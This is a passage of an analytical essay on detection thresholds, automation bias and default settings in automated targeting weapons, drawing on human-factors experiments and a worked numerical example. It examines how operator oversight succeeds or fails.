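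The operator's checks are also less useful if she can only look at what the machine has already looked at. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well a person and a simple alert can perform together under ideal conditions, which include each having independent information. If the person's d′ is 1 and the machine's is 2, their best combined d′ is about 2.06, so she adds almost nothing. If she also trusts the machine too little, the pair does worse than the machine alone. *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports an experiment in which joint performance fell as the person's information and the alarm's became more dependent on each other, and says such dependence is probably common in real life.

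This is an argument for replacing the operator if the only aim is to classify objects correctly and she sees nothing that the software does not. But people often know things that no sensor has measured. Swets and colleagues retell the psychologist Paul Meehl's story of a statistical rule that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema tomorrow. The rule is usually accurate, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, an operator may have heard on the radio that an airliner has declared an emergency and is descending towards her battery.

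The example also spaces the declared targets evenly over the hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each at the middle threshold. If they arrived at random moments instead, nearly half would come within 30 seconds of the one before, and the operator would sometimes fall behind. In veto mode, a short countdown could then expire before she checked an object, even though she would have had time to check it later. A raid makes this worse because everything arrives at once.

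She would also have to work at a steady pace for the whole hour. At the strictest threshold, she would have only about six minutes of checking to do in an hour, so her problem would be boredom instead. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on armoured-vehicle crews from the US National Academies, describes people as not well suited to watching for rare signals, particularly after disrupted sleep.

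If the base rate falls, the crew may not notice. With 2 valid targets in 1,000 objects instead of 20, the middle threshold still yields 68 declarations an hour, compared with 79 before, so the screen looks about as busy. But the share of declarations that are valid falls from 17% to 2%, and only someone who follows up the declared targets will discover that nearly all of them are wrong.

Finally, the theory normally treats the true state of the world as either signal or noise, with no overlap, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. Some military cases do not fit this division well. A lorry may carry ammunition in the morning and flour in the afternoon, and whether a fighter is surrendering may be unclear to everyone present. In such cases, the numbers of "valid" and "wrong" attacks depend on a judgement about who or what counts as a target,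 which the example takes for granted.

The bell-shaped curves are also a simplification. Real scores may have long tails, with a few civilian objects that look very much like targets. Raising the threshold would then remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

### The best threshold for a person and a machine together

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an automated monitor and a human one as a single detection system in which both watch noisy, partly correlated information. The threshold that gave the machine its best balance of hits and false alarms was not the best one for the pair. It is therefore a mistake to tune a detector by itself and then put a person in front of it, as designers often do. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload.

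The invented example shows the same thing. If a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad, the best threshold for the machine alone is about 2.9. It then declares only five objects an hour and finds three of the 20 valid targets. In consent mode, with an operator who takes 30 seconds to check each object and makes no mistakes, the best threshold is about 1.25. Checking then takes up exactly her whole hour, and she and the machine find 15 or 16 valid targets. At lower thresholds, false alarms start to take up time she needs for valid targets. If each check took two minutes, the best threshold would rise to about 2.0 and they would find about 10.

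Wickens and Colcombe summarise Sorkin and Woods as showing that the pair may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low. This is compatible with the example's recommendation to lower the threshold from 2.9 to 1.25, even though a lower threshold produces more false alarms. A few false alarms are worth checking if the system also finds more valid targets, but too many take up too much of the operator's time.

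Veit, Wilber and colleagues (2015), in *On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments*, found a similar pattern with real images. Their software detected cars, and people removed the false detections. The best threshold fell as more human time became available, even though lowering it made the software's own results worse.

Veit and colleagues also found that when people checked the software's least confident detections first, they reached the same accuracy in 62.9% less time than when they worked in random order. Whether this would help an overloaded weapon operator depends on the mode and the base rate. At the lowest threshold of the invented example, checking the lowest scores first in veto mode would reduce the wrong attacks only from 189 to about 184, because even the higher scores are mostly false alarms. In consent mode it helps to start with the highest scores instead. The operator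 would then find 15 or 16 valid targets rather than 7, the same result as raising the threshold to 1.25.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

Modern image detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, connected such a detector to a simulated gun turret. They describe the score as a number from 0 to 1 meant to express confidence that the object is a relevant target and lies inside the box drawn around it. In their simulations, the score helped predict the turret's accuracy against stationary targets, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the detection is correct.

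A detector can usually score targets above other objects and still give 0.9 to objects that are valid targets only six times in ten. To check the scores, testers have to collect many objects that scored about 0.9 and count how many were valid targets. The detector is *calibrated* if nine in ten were, and if the share of valid targets also matches the score at other levels.

Calibration holds only for the mix of objects in the test. Suppose half of the test images showed valid targets, and a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance that the object was one. If only 2% of the objects in the field are valid targets, the same score means a chance of about 16%, even if every kind of object looks exactly as it did in the test. A score of 0.9 gave odds of 9 to 1 when targets and other objects were equally common. With 49 other objects for every target, the odds fall to 9 to 49.

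FlytBase's *AI-R* (2025), a release note for civilian drone software, describes a slider that operators can move between 0% and 100% during a flight. The slider sets the minimum confidence for labelling a person or vehicle as detected, and the company says that lower values give more detections. An operator who sets it to 90% could reasonably expect nine out of ten labels to be correct, and may well not know that the setting cannot guarantee this. It is unclear how many weapons have a comparable control, but press reports describe commanders changing the threshold of Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people as suspected militants.

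### When conditions change but the setting does not

A threshold can also become more or less permissive without anyone changing it. Testers might choose 1.5 because it gave an acceptable mix of hits and false alarms on their test range. If the weapon then moves to a place where civilian vehicles look more like military ones, non-targets will score higher and more of them will exceed 1.5.

Suppose these scores rise by half a standard deviation in the invented example. d′ falls from 2 to 1.5, and false alarms at the middle threshold increase from 65 to about 156 an hour. The operator could previously check every declared target, but now has time to check only 120 of the 169 declared each hour. In veto mode, the system would make about 45 wrong attacks an hour with the same settings that produced none before.

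Sometimes the scores of both groups rise together, perhaps because a new camera has higher contrast. Then d′ doesn't change, but the effect is the same as lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0. The crew would see 172 declared targets an hour and might conclude that the enemy had become more active.

These shifts are hypothetical, but Swets and colleagues warn more generally that a statistical rule becomes less accurate when people apply it to cases that differ substantially from those used to build it. They mention mammography, where patients differ between university and community hospitals. Doctors can follow up many of their patients and correct the rule, but a military unit may never find out what it hit, especially if the weapon destroyed both the object and itself. The unit cannot easily retune a threshold without knowing which declarations were right.

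### The case for high sensitivity

Sometimes a low threshold is clearly the right choice. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best one. It uses *S*, which is how many times more likely a score exactly at the threshold is to come from a valid target than from something else. A low threshold has a low *S*. The best value is

*S* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (benefit of sparing a non-target + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

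The first factor is the odds against an object being a valid target. The second compares the stakes for valid and invalid objects. Targets that are common or very dangerous to miss justify a lower threshold.

The formula can also be used in reverse to work out what a given setting implies about values. In the invented example, with 49 other objects for every valid target, a threshold of 0.5 is best only if about 133 times as much is at stake with a valid target as with any other object. This assumes that the system attacks everything it declares a target. If an operator checks each declared target first, a false alarm may take only half a minute of her time, and a low threshold is much easier to justify.

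If half of the objects that the system examines are incoming missiles, a threshold of 0.5 is best when the stakes with a missile are only 2.7 times as high as with another object. At that threshold, three-quarters of the declared targets would be valid. A missed missile can kill much of a ship's crew, while a false alarm over empty sea may waste some ammunition. Few civilians are likely to be near an object that flies low and very fast towards a warship. Veto mode is easier to justify here for the same reasons, and because asking for consent takes time.

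Another argument for high sensitivity is that the threshold is often the only thing a crew can change quickly. Better discriminability takes a new sensor, new software or more training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose automated checker breaks down after its staff have lost practice. In one numerical illustration, the staff detect 21.5% of errors if they accept false alarms on 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they accept them on 20%, with no change in skill. A crew with a jammed radar can likewise detect more by accepting more false alarms, although those may get people killed. Wickens and Colcombe also thought that higher false-alarm rates could be justified, because their student pilots did better with the lower threshold than with the higher one, which missed more conflicts.

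False alarms can do harm even in missile defence. A ship whose Phalanx gun fires at false alarms may have no rounds left when a real missile comes. The gun could also mistake friendly jets returning to a carrier for missiles, because they too are fast and inbound. In cockpits, according to Swets and colleagues, frequent false warnings were so distracting that the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners. They also report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms. A navy that bought a missile-defence system this way would probably get one with a very low threshold.

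The high base rate also depends on what the crew allows the system to examine. Even in wartime, most objects around a ship are not missiles. Missiles are common among the examined objects only if the system ignores everything slow, distant or outbound. In the invented example, if a limit on area or speed removed nine in ten of the other objects and kept all 20 valid targets, a threshold of 0.5 would yield 49 declared targets an hour instead of 321. About 19 would still be valid, and the operator would have 73 seconds for each declared target. Crews that want high sensitivity can therefore make it safer by narrowing the search, provided the limit does not exclude real threats.

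## Do operators check what the machine proposes?

Operators are more likely to check a machine's proposals when they can see the evidence themselves and have time to look at it. In the worked example, the operator's checks were always correct, but in experiments people fail in two opposite ways. Some accept wrong advice, which is the best-known form of automation bias. Others, after too many false alarms, respond slowly to correct ones or stop responding. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect or, in hospitals, alarm fatigue.

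In a less visible form of automation bias, people overlook something because no alarm sounded. An air defence crew might miss a missile on the radar because the software never classified it as one. Most of the targeting experiments below measure only how people respond to advice, so they provide little evidence about this kind of mistake.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public sample included only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

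Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and used no real AI system.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to determine the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to be out of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

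The cadets mostly resisted wrong advice, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that their military and AI training may be the reason. This is plausible, but the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. They also found no link between participants' knowledge and experience of AI and their tendency to follow wrong advice. The cadets may instead have been better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public was right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI.

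The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Whether it was an AI or a human made little difference to them, and the young members of the public hardly reacted to either description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be right if the description were true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest. An officer who relies on such a label has to trust that whoever wrote it described the testing correctly.

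Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include many trials in which cadets kept a correct answer after the AI had confirmed it. The researchers count 229 rejections in the cadets' 516 trials, but only about half of those trials can have included correct advice. If the count were right, cadets would have rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice, even though their first answers were usually right and would have agreed with it.

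*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the earlier run of the same experiment, with 9,000 adults, that provides the comparison group. In that sample, people with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm, people with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The finding for people with the most AI background is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered the questions about AI knowledge correctly.

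### Advice that nobody can check

In another experiment, people followed wrong advice far more often. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

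The researchers ran this experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Some of the first answers had been wrong, but accuracy still fell after the robot disagreed, from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it ended below the 50% expected from random guessing.

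The participants did take the task seriously. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and those who first saw civilians were less willing to change their answer than those who first saw enemies. Participants were also less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one. The robot had even told them that it could make mistakes.

However, the participants had nothing to check the robot's answer against. The symbol was gone, their confidence averaged about 55%, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If two independent observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to go with the one who is more often right. Switching was therefore reasonable given what they believed about the robot, and the experiment gave them no way to find out that the belief was false.

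This probably explains much of the difference from the aircraft experiment, where participants could compare the picture with a guide. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it matters for weapon design. An operator who can zoom in on a camera picture is in a similar position to the cadets. An operator who sees only a red symbol and a confidence score is closer to the people with the robot, and telling her to "exercise judgement" will not help much.

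In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before receiving advice. An air defence operator usually sees the machine's classification first and may never form an independent view. Operators might therefore follow the machine even more readily than these participants did, although neither experiment tested this.

Relying on a machine can also affect the judgements people later make without it. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They kept making the same kind of error after the help ended, and extended it to ambiguous images. If operators learn in the same way, a crew that switches off a faulty system may still mistake the same kinds of objects for targets.

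### Redirecting missiles

The engineer Mary Cummings studied automation bias in weapon control two decades ago. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, she and Guerlain tested a display for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, someone has to choose which missile already in the air should attack it.

Sixty-four engineering students made this choice using a printed table of missiles and targets, once with a computer's ranking of three candidate missiles and once without it. Half of them also received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

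The ranking made the students faster but had no significant effect on their overall accuracy. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, but decided just as quickly, which suggests that the conflicting intelligence did not make many of them look again.

The experiment does not fully prove automation bias. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of information to consider, so their problem may have been harder. A better comparison would give other students the same intelligence without any ranking. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect, but they still removed the recommendation from the next prototype, which would list the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose.

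Cummings and Guerlain also cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than pilots without one when the aid's advice was accurate, and worse when the advice was wrong. Whether an aid helps therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how serious each mistake is.

### A veto over armed drones

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, come closest to testing veto mode. Twelve people, including students and active-duty military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, at one of four levels of automation. At the lower three levels, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. They worked from a table of times and targets at the lowest level and from a graphical timeline at the other two. At the highest level,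 the drones armed and fired automatically unless the participant, who had up to 30 seconds' warning, stopped them.

During the mission, commanders sometimes removed a target from the list by sending a message in a chat window. A participant who missed or forgot the message could destroy a target that was no longer authorised. This happened once when there were few changes of plan and seven times when there were many.

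According to the paper's abstract, operators in veto mode "exhibited evidence of automation bias", but the data hardly support this. Only three people worked at each level, and the number of wrong attacks did not differ significantly between levels. Participants at the lowest level also made more of these errors than those at the two middle levels, even though they fired the weapons themselves and so cannot have been relying on the computer to do it. There is clearer evidence that people attacked more wrong targets when they had more to do.

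That result still matters for veto mode. An operator with a 30-second warning can easily press the veto button in time, but she needs to remember a chat message from ten minutes ago to know that she should. If she is busy with three other drones and forgets the message, the attack goes ahead. In consent mode, the same busy operator might approve the attack by mistake, or might be too busy to approve anything.

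### After many false alarms

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are more harmful than misses. They distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is doing other work while it is silent. Plausibly, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses only reliance.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and the others had alarms of different quality. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

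| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Failures missed by the alarm | Participants' d′ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.4 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.9 seconds |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.9 seconds |

Participants whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse than those with no alarm. Even while their alarm was silent, they did worse at the joystick task than participants with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, although their alarm never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss, so people may conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

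The participants still responded to 93% of the true alarms, but took about 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for people with a perfect alarm. The delay suggests that they were checking the gauge. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms, so even people who have learned to distrust a machine can follow it when it is wrong. When the alarm missed many failures, participants caught about 95% of the ones it missed, perhaps because they knew they had to watch the gauge themselves.

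False alarms may not always do more harm than misses. In the cockpit experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did better with the lower threshold, at which about 28% of the alerts were false. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 44% of the alarms were false. People may tolerate some false alarms before the harm outweighs the benefit, but the two tasks differ too much to show where the limit lies. Dixon and colleagues also measured behaviour and did not ask participants how much they trusted the alarm.

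Weapons could easily produce a larger share of false alarms than this. In the invented example, 83% of the declared targets were false at the middle threshold, and 50% were false even at the strictest. After weeks under such conditions, an operator may go from hesitating to rejecting every alarm that does not look dramatic, including some of the few real targets.

### Does it help to know how reliable the machine is?

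Telling people how often a machine is right is an obvious remedy for relying on it too much or too little. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009 with 24 participants and a simulated rifle-mounted identification aid. The rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. Without an answer, the aid reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder.

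The aid's reliability varied during the experiment, and only half of the participants were told how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately to its reliability. This is encouraging because telling operators the figure is simple and needs no better sensor, but someone has to know the figure and be willing to share it. Jamieson told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that people in the field would not say how reliable such systems were "because that's sensitive information".

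A single figure can also become wrong when the base rate changes. A soldier who relied on a figure from a battlefield with few civilians would be far too ready to shoot in a town. Operators would need a figure for the place and the current settings, and probably a warning when either changes.

Training can fail too. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examined the design of Airbus and Boeing aircraft and found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The West Point result gives some hope for training, but training alone would leave operators to make up for a display that hides the evidence.

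### When operators follow and when they ignore

People seem most likely to follow wrong advice when the machine has usually been right and they cannot easily check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made this mistake more often with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, though the better system may still be safer overall because it makes fewer errors.

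People are also more likely to give in to the machine when they are unsure of their own judgement. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants who stood by their first answer had been about 66% confident in it, while those who gave in had been about 50% confident. An operator watching a distant dot on a screen is likely to be in the second group.

People are more likely to discount alarms when many have been false and each one interrupts other work. If a system's sensitivity is raised, operators may at first accept the additional false alarms as real because the system was reliable at its old setting. After seeing enough of them, they may start dismissing alarms without looking. No experiment here followed a crew through such a change, so this sequence is a guess.

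The attack mode determines what happens when operators ignore an alarm. In consent mode, the target is not attacked, even if it is an incoming missile. In veto mode, an operator who ignores alarms lets through the same attacks as one who believes every alarm. Alarm fatigue in veto mode therefore gives the machine more control, even though it looks like distrust of the machine.

Unfortunately, there is little evidence on veto mode. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments had to give an answer, and those with the gauge had to press a key to act on an alarm. Only Cummings and Mitchell let the weapon fire if a participant did nothing, and only three people worked in that mode.

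### From the laboratory to a weapon

No lives depended on these participants' decisions. Most were students or online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues state that the task they used bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Real stakes might make operators more careful, but stress, noise and lack of sleep could just as well make them rely more on the machine.

Some researchers have run tests in more realistic conditions. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision. Their rifles had an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. With live fire, researchers can study recoil, poor visibility and time pressure, but twelve people are too few to show much about how soldiers differ.

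People's accounts of how much they trust machines are more reassuring than their behavior. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, many participants questioned whether a robot could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people who give in to a machine may well tell themselves the decision was their own.

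Another difference is that the robot in that study advised on what was right, while a targeting system usually identifies objects for its operator. People may resist a machine's moral advice and still accept its identification, which can settle the moral question for them. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the robot only gave its opinion on whether the image had shown enemies or civilians. When it disagreed with participants, they went against their own first identification in over 60% of their decisions about firing.

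The experiments also leave out the chain of command. A participant who rejects the machine's advice does not have to explain herself to a superior, but a real operator might, especially if the target she spared turned out to be an enemy. Her commander could also order her to approve every proposal above a certain score, and she could then let an attack go ahead even though she saw that the machine was wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with any bias of the operator.

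## Who chooses the default settings, and why do they stay in place?

Developers, testers, doctrine writers and commanders usually shape a weapon's settings before the operator sees them, and each group has reasons to keep what the previous one chose. Some of these reasons are good. The engineers, for example, may understand the sensor far better than the crew does. But a setting can stay in place after the reason for it is gone, because changing it takes effort, permission and a willingness to take the blame if something goes wrong.

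### From the developer to the operator

Puscas points out that the operator can step in if earlier limits fail or the plan no longer fits the situation. But she can compensate for a bad setting only if she knows about it. The table below is a simplified reconstruction of who decides what, and armies will divide the work differently.

| Person | Decides | Knows | May not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The factory value and how far others can move it | How the software scores objects | Where the army will use the weapon |
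| Test authority | Whether the weapon is acceptable with that value | How it performed on the test range | The base rate in the next war |
| Doctrine writer | Which setting counts as normal and who may change it | Expected threats and past exercises | The situation on a given day |
| Commander | The setting for a mission | The mission and her orders | How many false alarms the setting will cause |
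| Operator | Whether to keep the setting during her shift | What is on the screen | Who chose the setting, and why |

Suppose the developer tests the system from the worked example on a range where half of the objects are valid targets. The system makes the fewest mistakes there with a threshold of 1.0, and 84% of the objects it declares targets are valid. The test authority approves the system with that threshold, and a doctrine writer puts 1.0 in the manual as the normal setting, partly because nobody has tested any other. The army then sends the system to a place where only 2% of objects are valid targets. Although everyone followed the procedure, only about 10% of the objects the system declares targets there are valid.

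A commander who expects a raid lowers the threshold to 0.5. A week later, her successor tells the crew to go back to normal, and they return to 1.0, which was never suitable for this place. The operator on duty that night is using a value that an engineer chose with a test range in mind. She could also lose a good setting by accident. If an earlier crew worked out a better threshold, but the software reloads the factory value when it restarts, she erases their setting when she restarts it to fix a frozen screen.

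Some operators may be unable to change the threshold. FlytBase's civilian drone software has a slider for it, and the company suggests low values for finding small or distant objects and high values for perimeter security, but it does not give the default value in its release note. A weapon manufacturer could instead put the control in a maintenance menu that the crew cannot access, so the crew would always use the default.

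### How strongly do defaults hold?

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an online experiment in which Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. In the experiment, 82% chose to donate when donation was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate. The default of not donating therefore led many people away from what they would probably have chosen without a default.

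Countries differ even more in organ donor registration. Johnson and Goldstein found sign-up percentages in the high nineties where people had to opt out and in the tens where they had to opt in, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). But more registered donors do not guarantee more transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of donation policies, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate and how many lives this saves. Similarly, a permissive default threshold may do little harm if the crew has time to check every declared target.

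Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Forty-six showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. White and colleagues mention a study in which 75% of parents agreed to a vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in, but only 52% agreed when vaccination was the default.

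Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three reasons people might stay with a default: they take it as a recommendation, they see it as the status quo, or switching is too much effort. Defaults had larger effects in studies where they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no clear difference, but the difficulty of switching varied little in these studies.

All three explanations could apply to weapons. A factory value looks like the engineers' recommendation, the previous watch's setting is the status quo, and changing either may require a superior's permission. But crews have training and checklists, and much stronger reasons to care about the outcome than someone filling in a form. None of these studies involved weapons, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured default effects in fielded weapons, so any figure would be a guess.

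The studies by White and colleagues are more directly relevant to veto mode, where the attack is the default and the operator has only seconds to reject it. Participants decided whether to give ten cents to charity, and in the main experiments some had only two seconds to choose. Pooled data from 2,359 people showed that when time was short, 78% donated if donation was the default and 33% if it was not. With more time, the figures were 61% and 51%, so the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 10.

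Some of the hurried participants may have run out of time to change the selection. This makes little difference in veto mode, because the weapon attacks whether the operator agreed or was too slow. In an experiment with 637 people, the gap among hurried participants was 46 points if they knew about the time limit and 65 points if they did not. A visible countdown might therefore help operators a little, although deciding about a ten-cent donation is very different from deciding about a missile attack.

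### Can users choose a better threshold?

One remedy for a bad default is to let operators adjust it. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) tested how well people do this. Seventy-two engineering students ran a simulated factory in which a signal turned red if a product seemed faulty and green if it seemed intact. They set the signal's threshold, which they could change after every ten products, and decided whether to make or discard each product.

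All participants knew the share of faulty products (15% or 85%) and how many points they would lose for each kind of mistake. One group received no further information. Another saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each threshold they considered, and a third saw how often a red or green signal would be right.

Botzer and colleagues measured the threshold as the natural logarithm of *S*, the ratio in the formula for the best threshold. On average, participants moved it in the right direction, but often not far enough:

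| What changed | Best shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of mistake cost more | 1.7 | Less than 0.5 |
| Share of faulty products (participants saw hit and false-alarm rates) | 3.5 | About 1.2 |
| Share of faulty products (participants saw how often signals would be right) | 3.5 | About 3.6 |

Earlier experiments had found the same tendency, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". People choose a less extreme threshold than the best one, whether that is high or low. For a weapon that searches for rare targets, the best threshold is high unless a miss is far worse than a wrong attack. When a high threshold is best, sluggish adjustment would leave it too low, and the weapon would attack too readily.

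Showing people how often the signals would be right only partly solved the problem. In a second experiment with 57 students, participants with this information reacted slightly too much to a change in the share of faulty products and far too little to a change in costs. A common strategy was to make one kind of signal right about 95% of the time and the other about 85%. Botzer and colleagues expect this approach to fail when faults are very rare, because people would choose thresholds so high that they would detect hardly any. An air defence crew that insisted on being right about most declared missiles could make the same mistake.

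The task was in some ways easier than a crew's, because participants could take as long as they liked to choose a threshold and learned after each product whether they had been right. Trained operators might still do better than the participants, who were students and could win about seven dollars. Bad adjustments may also sometimes do little damage. In an earlier experiment by Lehto and colleagues (1998), which Botzer and colleagues summarise, people who set their own thresholds did nearly as well as people whose threshold was optimised automatically, even though about 30% of their adjustments went in the wrong direction.

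Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed when users could get such a setting right and identified two obstacles. Users struggle to work out the correct threshold, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and they struggle to collect the necessary information. A crew irritated by false alarms might therefore make a system too strict, whereas sluggish adjustment would leave it too lenient when targets are rare. Both obstacles are probably worse in war, where a crew may need weeks to see enough real targets to estimate a hit rate, and the enemy may have changed tactics by then.

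Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds from a model and setting them automatically whenever possible. This would spare the crew a task that people do badly. But somebody would still have to specify for the model how bad it is to kill a civilian compared with missing a target. That is a moral and legal judgement, unlike a factory's estimate of the cost of discarding a good product, and the answer would become another default that the operator inherits.

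### Pressures towards permissive settings

People who choose settings also respond to what their organisation rewards and punishes. The effects of these incentives on weapon settings have to be inferred, but some could be large.

A ship's crew knows at once when a missile hits, and investigators will ask who failed to stop it, but a unit whose weapon destroys a farmer's lorry 30 kilometres away may record a destroyed military vehicle and never learn of the mistake. In the worked example, the best threshold for the machine alone was about 2.9 when both kinds of mistake counted equally, which would mean about three valid attacks and two wrong ones an hour.

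If the commander hears about only one in ten wrong attacks, they seem a tenth as harmful to her, and the threshold that looks best is about 1.8. At that setting the system makes about 12 valid attacks and 36 wrong ones an hour, but she learns of only three or four of the wrong ones. She could choose this setting without being callous, because about three-quarters of the attacks she knows about are valid, compared with only a quarter of all attacks.

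Target quotas add to this pressure because they reward volume. At a threshold of 1.5, the system declares 79 targets an hour, of which about 14 are valid. If headquarters orders the unit to double its number of targets, the crew can comply by lowering the threshold to about 1.06, but fewer than three of the 79 additional targets would be valid. Unless someone checked the targets afterwards, the unit would look twice as productive to headquarters.

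A crew has an obvious reason to turn up the sensitivity in an emergency, but there may be no obvious moment to turn it down again, because a raid could still come the next day. An officer who restores the stricter setting will have to explain her decision if a missile then gets through, whereas nobody is likely to ask why she left the setting alone. Unless the system returns to a stricter setting automatically, someone has to take that risk with no benefit to herself. After a few weeks, new crew members may also mistake the emergency level for the normal one.

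If buyers specify only a high hit rate, as buyers of cockpit warning systems often did, developers have a similar incentive to lower the threshold, because doing so is much cheaper than building a better sensor.

### Pressures towards caution

The strongest restraint is probably the fear of hitting one's own side. A navy that shoots down its own jet finds out immediately, so the commander faces the full consequences of the mistake. Caution can also keep a weapon from entering service. The Pentagon decided not to field LOCAAS because of the risk of unintended attacks. But fear of friendly fire mainly protects friendly forces. A commander can reduce that risk by using strict settings near her own troops and permissive ones everywhere else, which does not protect civilians on the other side.

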